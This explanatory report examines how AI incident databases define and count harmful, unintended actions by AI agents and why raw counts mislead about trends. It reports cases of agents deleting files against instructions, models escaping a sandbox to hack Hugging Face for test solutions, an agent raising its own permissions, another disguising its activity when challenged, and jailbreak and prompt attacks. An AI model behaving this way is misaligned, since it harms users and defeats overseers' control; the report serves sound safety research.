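# Defining and Counting Harmful, Unintended Actions by AI Systems: What Incident Data Can Show About Trends

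## What an incident count measures

An AI incident is a specific event in which an AI system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment. Several organisations keep public lists of incidents, and people cite the totals when they argue about whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. But the totals can differ widely from list to list. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared two of the best-known lists and found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Both lists rely mainly on news stories about the same technology, and much of the difference comes from how the two projects find events and decide what counts as a separate event.

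Many of the newer cases involve AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question with text, an agent works towards a goal in a loop. It reads the state of an inbox, a website or a code base, chooses a step, carries it out with a tool, looks at the result and chooses again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats this loop as what separates an agent from a single call to a model. An agent needs permissions to be useful, such as access to a login or a cryptocurrency wallet, and these let its errors take effect directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) introduces its catalogue of agent incidents with a case from July 2025, in which a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists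 cases for the AI Incident Database, includes one from May 2026 in which someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

An AI agent's harmful, unintended actions are harder to count than a chatbot's wrong answers. A wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody relies on it, so the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors that an incorrect chatbot reply on which nobody relies is usually not an incident. An agent's action can do harm without anyone relying on it. If an agent deletes a file, the owner may find out weeks later, or blame a software fault. It is also less clear what to count as a single mistake, since an agent that deletes 300 emails in one session could be said to have made one mistake or 300. And a deletion looks the same in a log whether or not the user wanted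 it, so the person counting has to know what the user, or the company that deployed the agent, had intended.

Answers and actions are not always easy to separate. In March 2026 an agent inside Meta gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, and for about two hours employees could see sensitive data they weren't authorized to see, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Still, in the catalogue of Kumar and colleagues, the agent itself acted in 380 of the 487 records, and a person acted on a system's output in only 36.

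The counts come from four kinds of source. News-based databases, including the two above, collect press stories and other public documents. Other projects, such as the Loss of Control Observatory (funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute), gather incidents that users post online. Developers and outside evaluators disclose some of the incidents they find, and the evaluation organisation METR keeps a catalogue of 44 such cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. A few laws, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities.

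### From an event to a record

A well-publicised case shows the stages. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw connected to her inbox, with instructions to ask for approval before acting. By Yue's account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) summarises, the agent began deleting emails anyway and kept going despite her repeated commands to stop. Yue said it had lost the instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses a long history to fit its working memory. She had to shut it down from the computer it was running on.

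Yue was watching when this event happened, and noticed it. If an agent had removed a dozen old newsletters overnight, perhaps nobody would ever have noticed.

Yue then posted about the episode, and Fortune (2026) wrote that for one day she was the most talked about person at Meta. In these projects, a report is a document or post that describes an incident, and one incident can have many reports. The story was news because Yue is an alignment director. An accountant who lost control of an agent in the same way might have told only a few colleagues. Many events are never reported publicly. The public databases hold only what someone has publicly reported or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, so they omit failures that a company records only in its internal log.

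Next, a database's editors have to accept the event. Their criteria vary by project, but they generally look for a specific occurrence, a causal role for AI, and harm or something close to it. The accounts of Yue's inbox differ on the harm. The AI Incident Database describes the agent as trying to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. This difference matters a good deal for grading severity, but it did not keep the event out of either list, because the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm, meaning an event that would readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not stopped it.

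Editors or software must also merge duplicate reports. At the AI Incident Database, editors attach a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the existing record, so that the event still counts once. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles about the same event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does so within a rolling four-day window, so articles further apart may be counted as separate events. Five days after the entry on Yue, the monitor has another, the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), which draws partly on articles about an OpenClaw agent deleting emails until someone intervened. This is probably the same event, but the entry does not name Yue, so the overlap is unproven. The entry also includes deleted hard-drive data and a separate security flaw, so it counts several events as one.

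Finally, each incident needs a date. The AI Incident Database dates the Yue incident to 23 February 2026, but its editors created the record on 18 June, so the case appears under February in a chart by incident date and under June in a chart by date of entry. A chart of February incidents drawn in March would have missed it. Because of such delays, the most recent months in the database tend to be undercounted. When nobody can establish when an event took place, Atherton and McGregor let editors use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report, or, as a last resort, the article's publication date.

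### The count as a product

These stages work as filters, and Mengesha and colleagues stress that the biases at successive filters multiply. A simple formula captures this:

recorded count = exposure × incident rate × share noticed × share of those reported × share of those admitted

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of agent sessions, tasks or tool calls. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The last three terms describe people and institutions rather than AI systems. When these terms differ across incidents or years, the result is reporting bias, a systematic difference between the incidents that occur and those that are counted.

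An invented example shows how much those three terms can affect the count. Suppose agents run 1,000,000 sessions in Year 1 and 3,000,000 in Year 2, with one incident per 10,000 sessions in both years. Users notice half of the incidents each year. They report 10% of what they notice in Year 1 and 20% in Year 2, after newspapers run stories about rogue agents. The database includes 80% of the reported incidents in both years.

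| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 300 |
| Incidents that users notice | 50 | 150 |
| Incidents that users report | 5 | 30 |
| Incidents in the database | 4 | 24 |

The count rises sixfold because use triples and people become twice as willing to report incidents, while the agents' risk per session stays the same. If developers had halved the incident rate between the two years, the database would still have grown from 4 records to 12, and the agents would have seemed three times as risky even though they had become safer.

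An outsider sees only the two counts, 4 and 24. Those counts would also have resulted if use and reporting had stayed constant and agents had become six times as dangerous. Telling these two explanations apart requires information from outside the database on at least some of the other terms.

The formula assumes exactly one record per admitted incident, but missed duplicates push the count up. It also uses a single average for each share, although the chance of passing a filter varies widely with the kind of incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that the method favours acute and socially alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

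A database that caught 4% of incidents every year would still show the trend correctly, though its counts would be far too low. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers partly because stable biases cancel out. But the share of AI incidents that databases catch is probably not stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, describes two opposite drifts in the AI Incident Database: public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. The paper suggests that the under-reporting heavily dominates, in which case a raw count would understate growth, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. For agents, which have been newsworthy only recently, the over-reporting could well be the larger effect.

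The count also depends on how much editors search for incidents. After reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton went back through earlier local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 records the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred there.

Older industries have the same difficulty, though some have made more progress with it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. An analyst can use that figure to estimate the number of collisions from the number of reports, but no such figure exists for most AI incidents. Some aviation reporting lacks one too. As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA states that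 reports to its voluntary aviation safety scheme cannot establish either the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

### Four claims that a rising count can suggest

In August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Loss of Control Observatory had counted more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The full headline also cited researchers' warnings of growing risks. The OECD's monitor then filed coverage of these figures as a separate AI incident, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so the Observatory's count added one incident to the OECD's. The machine-written summary of that entry treats a larger number of reports, a larger number of harmful events and "worsening deception and misalignment" as if each followed from the one before.

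That more incidents are *recorded* is what the observatory's figures show, and the only thing a count establishes unaided.

To conclude from the count that more incidents *occurred* in July than in June, we must either assume that the shares of incidents noticed, reported and included in the count stayed roughly constant, or correct for the change. A surge in posting is an obvious alternative explanation for a near doubling in one month, and so is a surge in use.

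Whether agents are riskier per use also depends on exposure, so risk per use can fall even as the number of occurrences rises. Mengesha and colleagues found this pattern in chatbots rather than agents. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a failure when the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the number of conversations in which a failure could have happened rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Failures therefore rose by two thirds, while the failure rate fell from roughly six in ten to one in three. These figures rely heavily on extrapolation from OpenAI's own data, but they show how a public health official could reasonably focus on the rising total while a person choosing a chatbot focuses on the falling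 rate.

Not every denominator is suitable. The OECD says on its monitor's front page that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Dividing by all AI news corrects for how much journalists write about AI, but not for how much people use it. Sessions are also an imperfect unit, because an agent that works for six hours has more chances to go wrong than one that works for six minutes.

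An incident count cannot show whether incidents are becoming more severe, because it gives a deleted newsletter and a deleted company database the same weight. Grading each record by severity helps only if the mix of sources stays the same. In the registry of Kumar and colleagues, actual harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures that had no attacker, but in only 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities that researchers or vendors disclosed responsibly. A year with fewer security disclosures would therefore look more harmful on average, even if no incident were worse. The most severe cases may also be missing. METR says of its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

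## When an action counts as harmful and unintended

"Harmful" and "unintended" are separate tests, and an event can pass one while failing the other. A scammer who clones a voice to steal money does harm on purpose. A coding agent that saves a file after its user has forbidden all changes acts against the user's wishes but may harm nobody. Each of the main counting projects defines the events it counts mostly by one of the two tests. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor use harm, while METR and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the London think tank behind the Loss of Control Observatory, use behaviour that somebody did not want. None of the four sets out to count exactly the events that pass both tests.

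### How much harm is enough

Atherton and McGregor define an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people ..." in which an AI system is implicated. Editors rely on what public sources allege and do not judge whether each allegation is true. They accept many kinds of harm, including injury, psychological harm, financial loss, damage to a reputation and interference with civil liberties. Small harms may qualify, such as those from an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a lawyer later corrected. Ordinary friction, such as an annoyed user or a product that fails to answer, does not. An outage that thousands of people report counts only if it had a further consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

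An event counts as near harm only if whatever stopped it was independent of the system. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Similarly, an AI agent's attempt to delete a folder would usually not qualify if the agent's own permission system blocks it, but it can qualify if a user happens to notice and stops the agent. Two agents that attempt the same number of deletions could therefore produce very different numbers of near harms, depending on who or what stops them.

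The OECD's monitor draws its line at actual harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm in at least one of four classes:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
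- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. The robot that a worker stops in time is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definition. A published security flaw that nobody has exploited could also be an OECD hazard, but in the AI Incident Database it is an "issue", the category for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. These differences make the two lists hard to compare. Comparing only incidents leaves out the OECD's near harms, while adding the OECD's hazards brings in cases that the AI Incident Database treats as issues.

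CLTR and METR count incidents whether or not they caused harm. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes CLTR's method and the 698 incidents it found in posts on X. The paper defines scheming as the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals", but the count also includes "scheming-related" events, which may show only misalignment or only covertness. A language model scores the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, and a post needs at least 5 to enter the count. The model grades harm separately, on a scale whose lowest grade, "none", covers behaviour with no adverse consequence for any person, organisation or system.

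METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). The tiers of both scores depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, rather than the damage done. An agent that cheats on one of METR's own tests can be included even if the only damage is an unusable test result.

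Harmless cases are worth collecting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare them to near misses in aviation, which can reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. But a collection made to find weaknesses can't also serve as a count of harm.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a stricter definition than any of these. It recognises AI harm only when an entity experienced a harm that someone can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. CSET's annotators applied this definition to part of the AI Incident Database, whose *CSETv1 Charts* give the results by sector. In information and communication, 59 of 82 incidents met the definition, and in transport and storage 21 of 28 did. The choice of definition therefore lowers the count by at least a quarter in each of these sectors, even though the events are the same. The published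 annotations also record whether the harm fell on a specific entity that someone could in principle identify, or only on a class of people. Deleted files nearly always have an identifiable owner, so agent incidents may pass this test more often than cases of diffuse bias.

### Whose intention

The user who instructs an agent, the organisation that deploys it, the company that developed it, and anyone else its actions affect may each have a view of what it should do. In many cases they all agree. For example, neither Summer Yue nor the makers of her agent wanted it to delete her emails.

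The developer's and the user's wishes conflict in a case on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had jailbroken its coding agent, Claude Code, and used it to automate 80–90% of a series of intrusions against roughly 30 targets. The group, as the user, got what it wanted, but neither Anthropic nor the targets wanted this. The campaign counts as unintended if the term means contrary to the developer's wishes, but as misuse if it means contrary to the user's.

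Whether an action was unintended cannot depend on what affected third parties wanted. Hardly anyone wants to be hacked or defrauded, so under that test nearly every harm would count as unintended, and the term would no longer distinguish some harmful actions from others. What third parties suffer is relevant to whether the action was harmful.

Users and deployers can also want different things. Suppose an airline instructs its AI customer-service agent to refuse refunds whenever the rules leave any doubt, and the agent refuses a passenger with a good claim. The passenger, who is the user, wanted a refund, but the agent followed the airline's instructions. An analyst studying whether companies can control their agents would exclude this case, while a consumer organisation would probably want to include it.

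METR refers only to the user, and when the case comes from a test, the user is in effect the evaluator who set the task. CLTR's wording varies. In the introduction to their paper, Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe misalignment as a departure from the intentions or interests of "developers or deployers", but in the discussion they refer to the user's or developer's intentions. The instructions to the language model that scored the posts list the user, developer and deployer. Those instructions matter most because the scores were based on them. They are broad enough that an agent could do exactly what its user asked and still count as misaligned because it went against its developer's interests. But they also tell the model to give a score of 0 to jailbreaks and deliberate misuse, unless the agent went further than the user had engineered it to go. The Claude Code espionage would therefore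 probably fall outside CLTR's count, even though it went against the developer's wishes.

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD considers intent when deciding what to include. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include documented harm whether it was accidental, negligent or malicious. The OECD's definition covers harm from the "use" of an AI system, whatever the purpose. Both totals therefore mix frauds and deepfakes with accidents, so neither can be used to count unintended harms. Atherton and McGregor suggest that a record can be viewed as misuse, failure or a security incident. Failure, in which a system does something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations", comes closest to unintended harm. But the three can overlap, and they are meant as aids to analysis rather than as types of record.

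The database's role tags show who ran the system and who was harmed, but not what any of them had wanted. Its record of the home-directory deletion discussed below lists the same man as deployer and harmed party. Its record of the attack on Hugging Face lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party.

"Unintended" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the agent's intentions or to people's. METR describes its cases as ones in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions", and CLTR tells its scoring model to treat a doubtful case as a mundane error. Both projects focus on purposeful behaviour, so they tend to leave out simple mistakes, which most people would think of first as unintended harms. A purposeful break-in that no human wanted is also unintended. It is easier to use "unintended" only to mean that no human wanted the action, and to record separately whether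 the agent made a mistake or acted purposefully.

### Fields that try to recover intention

Outside researchers have added labels to the AI Incident Database that could in principle separate accidents from misuse. CSET's early annotations, on the database's *CSETv0* page, include a field called "Probable level of intent". Annotators chose "Deliberate or expected" if the system very probably acted more or less as at least one party responsible for it expected. They chose "Accident" if the harm very probably arose because the system acted unexpectedly, and "Unclear" if the evidence was thin or contradictory. Of 100 incidents, they labeled 72 as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected and 24 as unclear. Another field records whether harm occurred. Annotators recorded harm in 41 cases and near misses in 15, and could not tell in the other 44.

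Together, these two fields let someone with the records select the accidents that caused harm, which is very nearly what a reader needs, but the labels cover few incidents and hardly any recent ones. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (*Lessons for Editors*, 2024) counted 214 incidents classified under CSET's harm taxonomy. CSET reached nearly 300 by June 2024 and then discontinued the work. The wave of agent incidents came after that, and the Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database a year later. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which sorts more than 200 cases into six mechanisms, some intentional and some unintentional, relies on the same annotations.

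A newer set of labels covers far more of the database. It comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks with a "causal taxonomy" of three variables. Simon Mylius, one of the authors of *Scheming in the wild*, applied it to the incidents automatically. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives these results for 988 incidents:

| Variable | What it records | Results |
|---|---|---|
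| Entity | The main cause of the risk | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal" | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Whether end users were already using the product | After deployment 958, before 22, other 8 |

By these labels, 42% of the incidents were intentional, so the database's total considerably overstates the number of AI accidents. CSET's annotators had found only 4 deliberate or expected cases in 100. The two figures cover different incidents and are based on different definitions, so the gap between them is not evidence that misuse has grown tenfold.

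The definition of the intent variable does not specify whose goal it refers to, a weakness that matters especially for agents. Only 289 incidents have a human or "other" as their main cause, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have AI as theirs. Some of these may involve systems that a person deliberately built to deceive, which is the example in the definition. Others may involve systems that pursued a goal nobody had given them. Both kinds can be labelled as intentional and caused by AI, although a count of unintended harm should include only the second.

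Automatic labelling adds some noise. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which runs a language model over reports from the same database, also grades harm in 13 categories on a five-level scale. The lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so selecting every incident with a harm grade would still include harmless ones. According to MIT, the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but MIT still advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative and check them with further analysis.

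### Five cases under four definitions

The five cases below make the differences easier to see. Two are real agent incidents, one is a study that the OECD's monitor listed as an incident, and two are simple illustrations.

In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent misread a variable that holds the home directory's path and ran a delete command on the entire directory. OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports. Its employee Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model would try to redefine the variable to set up a temporary folder, make "an honest mistake" and delete the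 home directory.

The same month, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox during a test of their hacking abilities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* describes how they found a vulnerability in a proxy, got past its network boundaries and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they accessed solutions to the test.

The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* is about a study by researchers at UC Riverside, Microsoft, Nvidia and elsewhere. They found that desktop agents often pursued tasks without regard to safety or context, deleting databases, disabling firewalls or falsifying documents.

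In the scam case, a criminal clones a relative's voice and the victim pays. In the robot case, the robot detects its own fault and stops. The verdicts are based on each project's written definition, whether or not the project has listed the case.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | CLTR | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a founder's home directory | Incident: he lost files | Incident: harm to property | Unclear: CLTR excludes mundane errors but has counted similar deletions | Probably no: a mistaken path is not a knowing step against the user |
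| OpenAI models compromise Hugging Face during a test | Incident: the test reached a real company's systems | Incident: disruption of infrastructure | Probably no: the behaviour fits, but CLTR leaves out tests | Probably yes: the models went beyond their bounds to get the solutions |
| Voice-cloning scam | Incident: misuse counts | Incident: the use of AI led to a loss | No: a person misused the tool | No: the tool did what its user wanted |
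| Study of desktop agents | Issue at most: the failures stayed inside testing | Listed as an incident, but a hazard at most if only test systems suffered | No: an experiment | Probably no: the agents acted blindly, not knowingly against the user |
| Robot detects its own fault and stops | Usually no: a built-in safeguard worked | Not an incident, arguably a hazard | No: nothing misaligned or covert | No: no step against the user |

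The four definitions agree only on the robot, which none of them would count as an incident. Shumer's case is the clearest example of an action that was both harmful and unintended, since he lost files he wanted to keep and OpenAI did not want them deleted. METR's definition probably excludes it because the agent made a mistake. CLTR's rule also suggests excluding it, but CLTR does not apply the rule that way in practice. The incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted include Claude's deletion of a home directory, which 11 posts described. They acknowledge that there is no sharp line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals, and that some of the more serious losses could have been failures of capability.

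The desktop-agent study shows a different gap, between a definition and its application. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's entry refers to "realized harm", but the entry names no person or company that lost anything. Studies like this normally run on simulated desktops, where a deleted database belongs to nobody. If this one did, it is a hazard at most under the OECD's definition, and the monitor's total includes an incident in which no harm occurred. The Hugging Face attack better fits the definition of an incident. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to a malfunction during testing, but the intrusion happened on another company's systems.

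MIT's labels would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face case. The models broke in to get test solutions, so coders would mark the outcome as intentional if they considered the models' goal and unintentional if they considered OpenAI's. The timing is also arguable, because the activity lasted from early July until the 13th, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, on the 9th, while another was still unreleased.

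### Hard boundaries

**Foreseeable side effects.** OpenAI had warned of the risk before users lost their files, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). In that sense the company expected some deletions, though it did not want any. For most purposes it would be a mistake to apply CSET's label "Deliberate or expected" here, even if a literal reading might allow it, because a developer could then turn accidents into expected events by publishing more warnings. A better rule is to call an outcome intended if the person wanted it or knowingly accepted it as a consequence of the task. A user who tells an agent to free up disk space, knowing that some programs will start more slowly afterwards, has accepted the slower start. Shumer had not accepted the loss of his home directory. Whether OpenAI had accepted it on its users' behalf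 is a question about responsibility and does not change what Shumer wanted.

When an instruction is vague, it can be hard to tell whether an action was unintended. One user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to "clear the cache", and it deleted everything on the D: drive, including years of photographs and client work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as a misinterpretation and count it. The case is fairly easy because no sensible reading of the instruction covers the whole drive. In a harder case from the AI Incident Database, Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop. Organising can involve throwing things away, and an agent has to guess which things.

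Atherton and McGregor's phrase "reasonable expectations" works well enough for wishes the user didn't state, since few people would expect an agent to delete family photos without asking. METR's word "clearly" is stricter and would exclude many cases where the user's wishes were open to interpretation. Sometimes the developer's rules cover what the user didn't specify. OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent $31.43 on an unauthorised purchase despite a safety protocol, so a coder can judge that case without knowing exactly how the user phrased the request.

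An AI agent can disobey a user without causing harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file to disk. The agent ignored a limit the user had set, but an unwanted file may do no damage. CLTR can count such an event, while the AI Incident Database would class it as an "issue" at most, unless something worse nearly followed.

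It can be difficult to decide whether an action nearly caused harm. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on one of Anthropic's Mythos models tried to get its code past the human maintainer of a software project. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. If the code would have damaged the project, the event was a near harm, because the maintainer was the independent factor that prevented harm; otherwise, the event was only disobedience. The AI Incident Database has a record that appears to cover the same evaluations and lists open-source maintainers as affected parties. This listing doesn't settle the question, because the "affected parties" field includes both harmed and nearly harmed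 parties.

**Losses restored from backup.** The developer Joey Kudish said that GPT-5.6 Sol finished his task correctly, then began an unrequested cleanup that deleted files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Because the backups limited the damage only after the deletion, this was a repaired harm rather than a near harm. The AI Incident Database's treatment of corrected court filings suggests the same view. The size of the harm depends on the repair. On CLTR's scale, a harm is "low" when routine corrective action is enough and "medium" when the response takes escalation, specialist expertise or significant work. On CSET's early scale, Kudish's loss would probably be "negligible", the level for a minor inconvenience that is easy to remedy.

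Harm that occurs before a repair also counts, even if the repair restores everything that was lost. In April 2026 an agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental businesses, along with its volume-level backups. During the 30-hour outage that followed, rental businesses across the United States could not reach their reservation records, according to the founder's account in SOFX's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Entire Database in Nine Seconds* (2026).

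### The fields a reader needs

To identify harmful and unintended actions in any of these sources, a reader needs a few facts about each incident, besides evidence that the AI system made a difference to the outcome. The sources record some of these facts, and the reader has to work out the rest from the underlying reports. The two agent cases show how to use these facts.

| Field | Possible values | Home-directory deletion | Hugging Face |
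|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Harm, near harm, hazard, no harm, unknown | Harm | Harm |
| Who suffered, and what | Free text | Shumer: lost files | Hugging Face: intrusion into its systems |
| Repair | Full, partial or none, with the effort it took, or unknown | Unknown | Intrusion contained, test solutions already accessed |
| What the user, deployer and developer each wanted | Wanted, accepted, not wanted, unknown | Not wanted by Shumer (user and deployer) or OpenAI (developer) | Not wanted by OpenAI (all three roles) |
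| Basis for that judgement | Instruction or log, a party's own account, coder's inference | Accounts by Shumer and OpenAI | OpenAI's account |
| Setting | Ordinary use, contained test, test with outside effects | Ordinary use | Test with outside effects |
| Agent's conduct | Mistake, purposeful, unclear | Mistake, by OpenAI's account | Purposeful |

A reader who wants to count harm that the user did not intend would keep the incidents with "harm" in the first row and "not wanted" for the user in the fourth. This keeps both cases and excludes the voice-cloning scam, as well as the desktop study if its agents damaged only test systems. The reader can then use the setting to separate accidents in everyday use from tests that went wrong. The reader needs the agent's conduct only for comparisons with CLTR or METR.

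Each field needs an "unknown" value. Without one, coders will tend to guess, and the total won't show which cases were guesses. Counting the unknowns separately gives a range. Among CSET's 100 early incidents, between 72 and 96 were accidents, depending on how many of the 24 unclear cases were accidents, and between 41 and 85 caused actual harm.

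## Dividing causation between the user, the model and others

Matt Shumer lost his home directory because a sub-agent misread a variable and because the agent was able to delete the whole directory. He would have kept his files if either had been different. Most agent incidents have several causes like this, and different people could have removed them: the user, the company that deployed the agent, the developer of the model, and sometimes a stranger. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor can list an event once they establish that an AI system was involved, without settling how much of the outcome was due to the model.

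### Tests of involvement

Atherton and McGregor give the AI Incident Database's editors a but-for test. An editor asks whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If not, the system is "implicated", and the event passes this part of the review. The system need not be the only or main cause, and "implicated" does not mean that the developer broke the law or that the system had a technical defect. A leak of employee data collected for an AI program fails the test if ordinary access controls left the data exposed. The database leaves such a case out because no AI component caused the leak.

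The OECD's definition is wider because it requires only that an AI system lead to harm "directly or indirectly", with no limit on how indirect the link can be. The OECD uses language models to apply this definition to the news. According to the OECD, a small model filters summaries of events, a larger one classifies those that remain, and the models then repeat the process on the individual articles. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one. The causal judgement therefore depends heavily on how journalists described the cause, and several articles based on one anonymous account can determine the label even if another article disputes that account.

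Neither test separates a careless instruction from a model error. Suppose two people each lose a folder of client work. One told an agent with full access to "get rid of the old stuff", and the agent counted the folder as old. The other named the exact folder to delete, but the agent got the path wrong and deleted the client work instead. Only the first user was careless, but both events pass both tests because neither folder would have been lost without the agent. The but-for test does exclude cases where the user names the wrong folder and the agent deletes it as told, because the user would probably have made the same mistake by hand.

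The but-for test can't show that the vague instruction was, for example, 30% of the cause and the model's bad guess 70%. The vague instruction, the full access, the bad guess and the lack of a backup were all necessary for the loss, so each passes the test completely. Dividing the blame requires a further judgement about who behaved less reasonably, and neither project has a rule for making it. The AI Incident Database's definition of an AI system makes this harder, because the "system" can include human operators and organisational workflows as well as the model. An editor who imagines the event without the system may therefore be removing the careless user too.

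### An agent's causal chain

A more useful approach is to follow the event step by step and ask what went wrong at each point.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request is vague, mistaken or in conflict with another instruction | User, or deployer through standing instructions |
| Permissions | The agent has access to more files, accounts or money than the task needs | User or deployer; developer through the default settings |
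| Content the agent reads | A web page, email or document is out of date, false or malicious | Whoever wrote it; developer through filters |
| Model's decision | The model misunderstands the request, loses track of a limit or chooses a drastic method | Developer |
| Tool call | The command contains the wrong path, amount or recipient | Developer of the model or of the software around it |
| Confirmation | Nobody has to approve the action, or the person approving it cannot judge it | Developer, deployer or user |
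| Backups | None exist, or the agent can delete them too | User or deployer |

The people in the right-hand column may never have used the agent. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website crashed because of "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Whoever left that wiki out of date contributed to the crash, though probably without knowing that an agent would read it.

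Requiring human confirmation can do very little to prevent errors. CSET describes voice-recognition software that a testing organisation used to look for cheating in English tests taken by immigrants to the UK. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have made the reviewers doubt it, but they still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. A coder who saw only that two people had approved each decision might blame the reviewers and overlook the software's role. Similarly, a user who has approved forty harmless commands from an AI agent may well approve the next one without checking it.

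*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and include the task, the tools and permissions, and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly among possible actions, or carry out a good choice wrongly. The term "cognitive" does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

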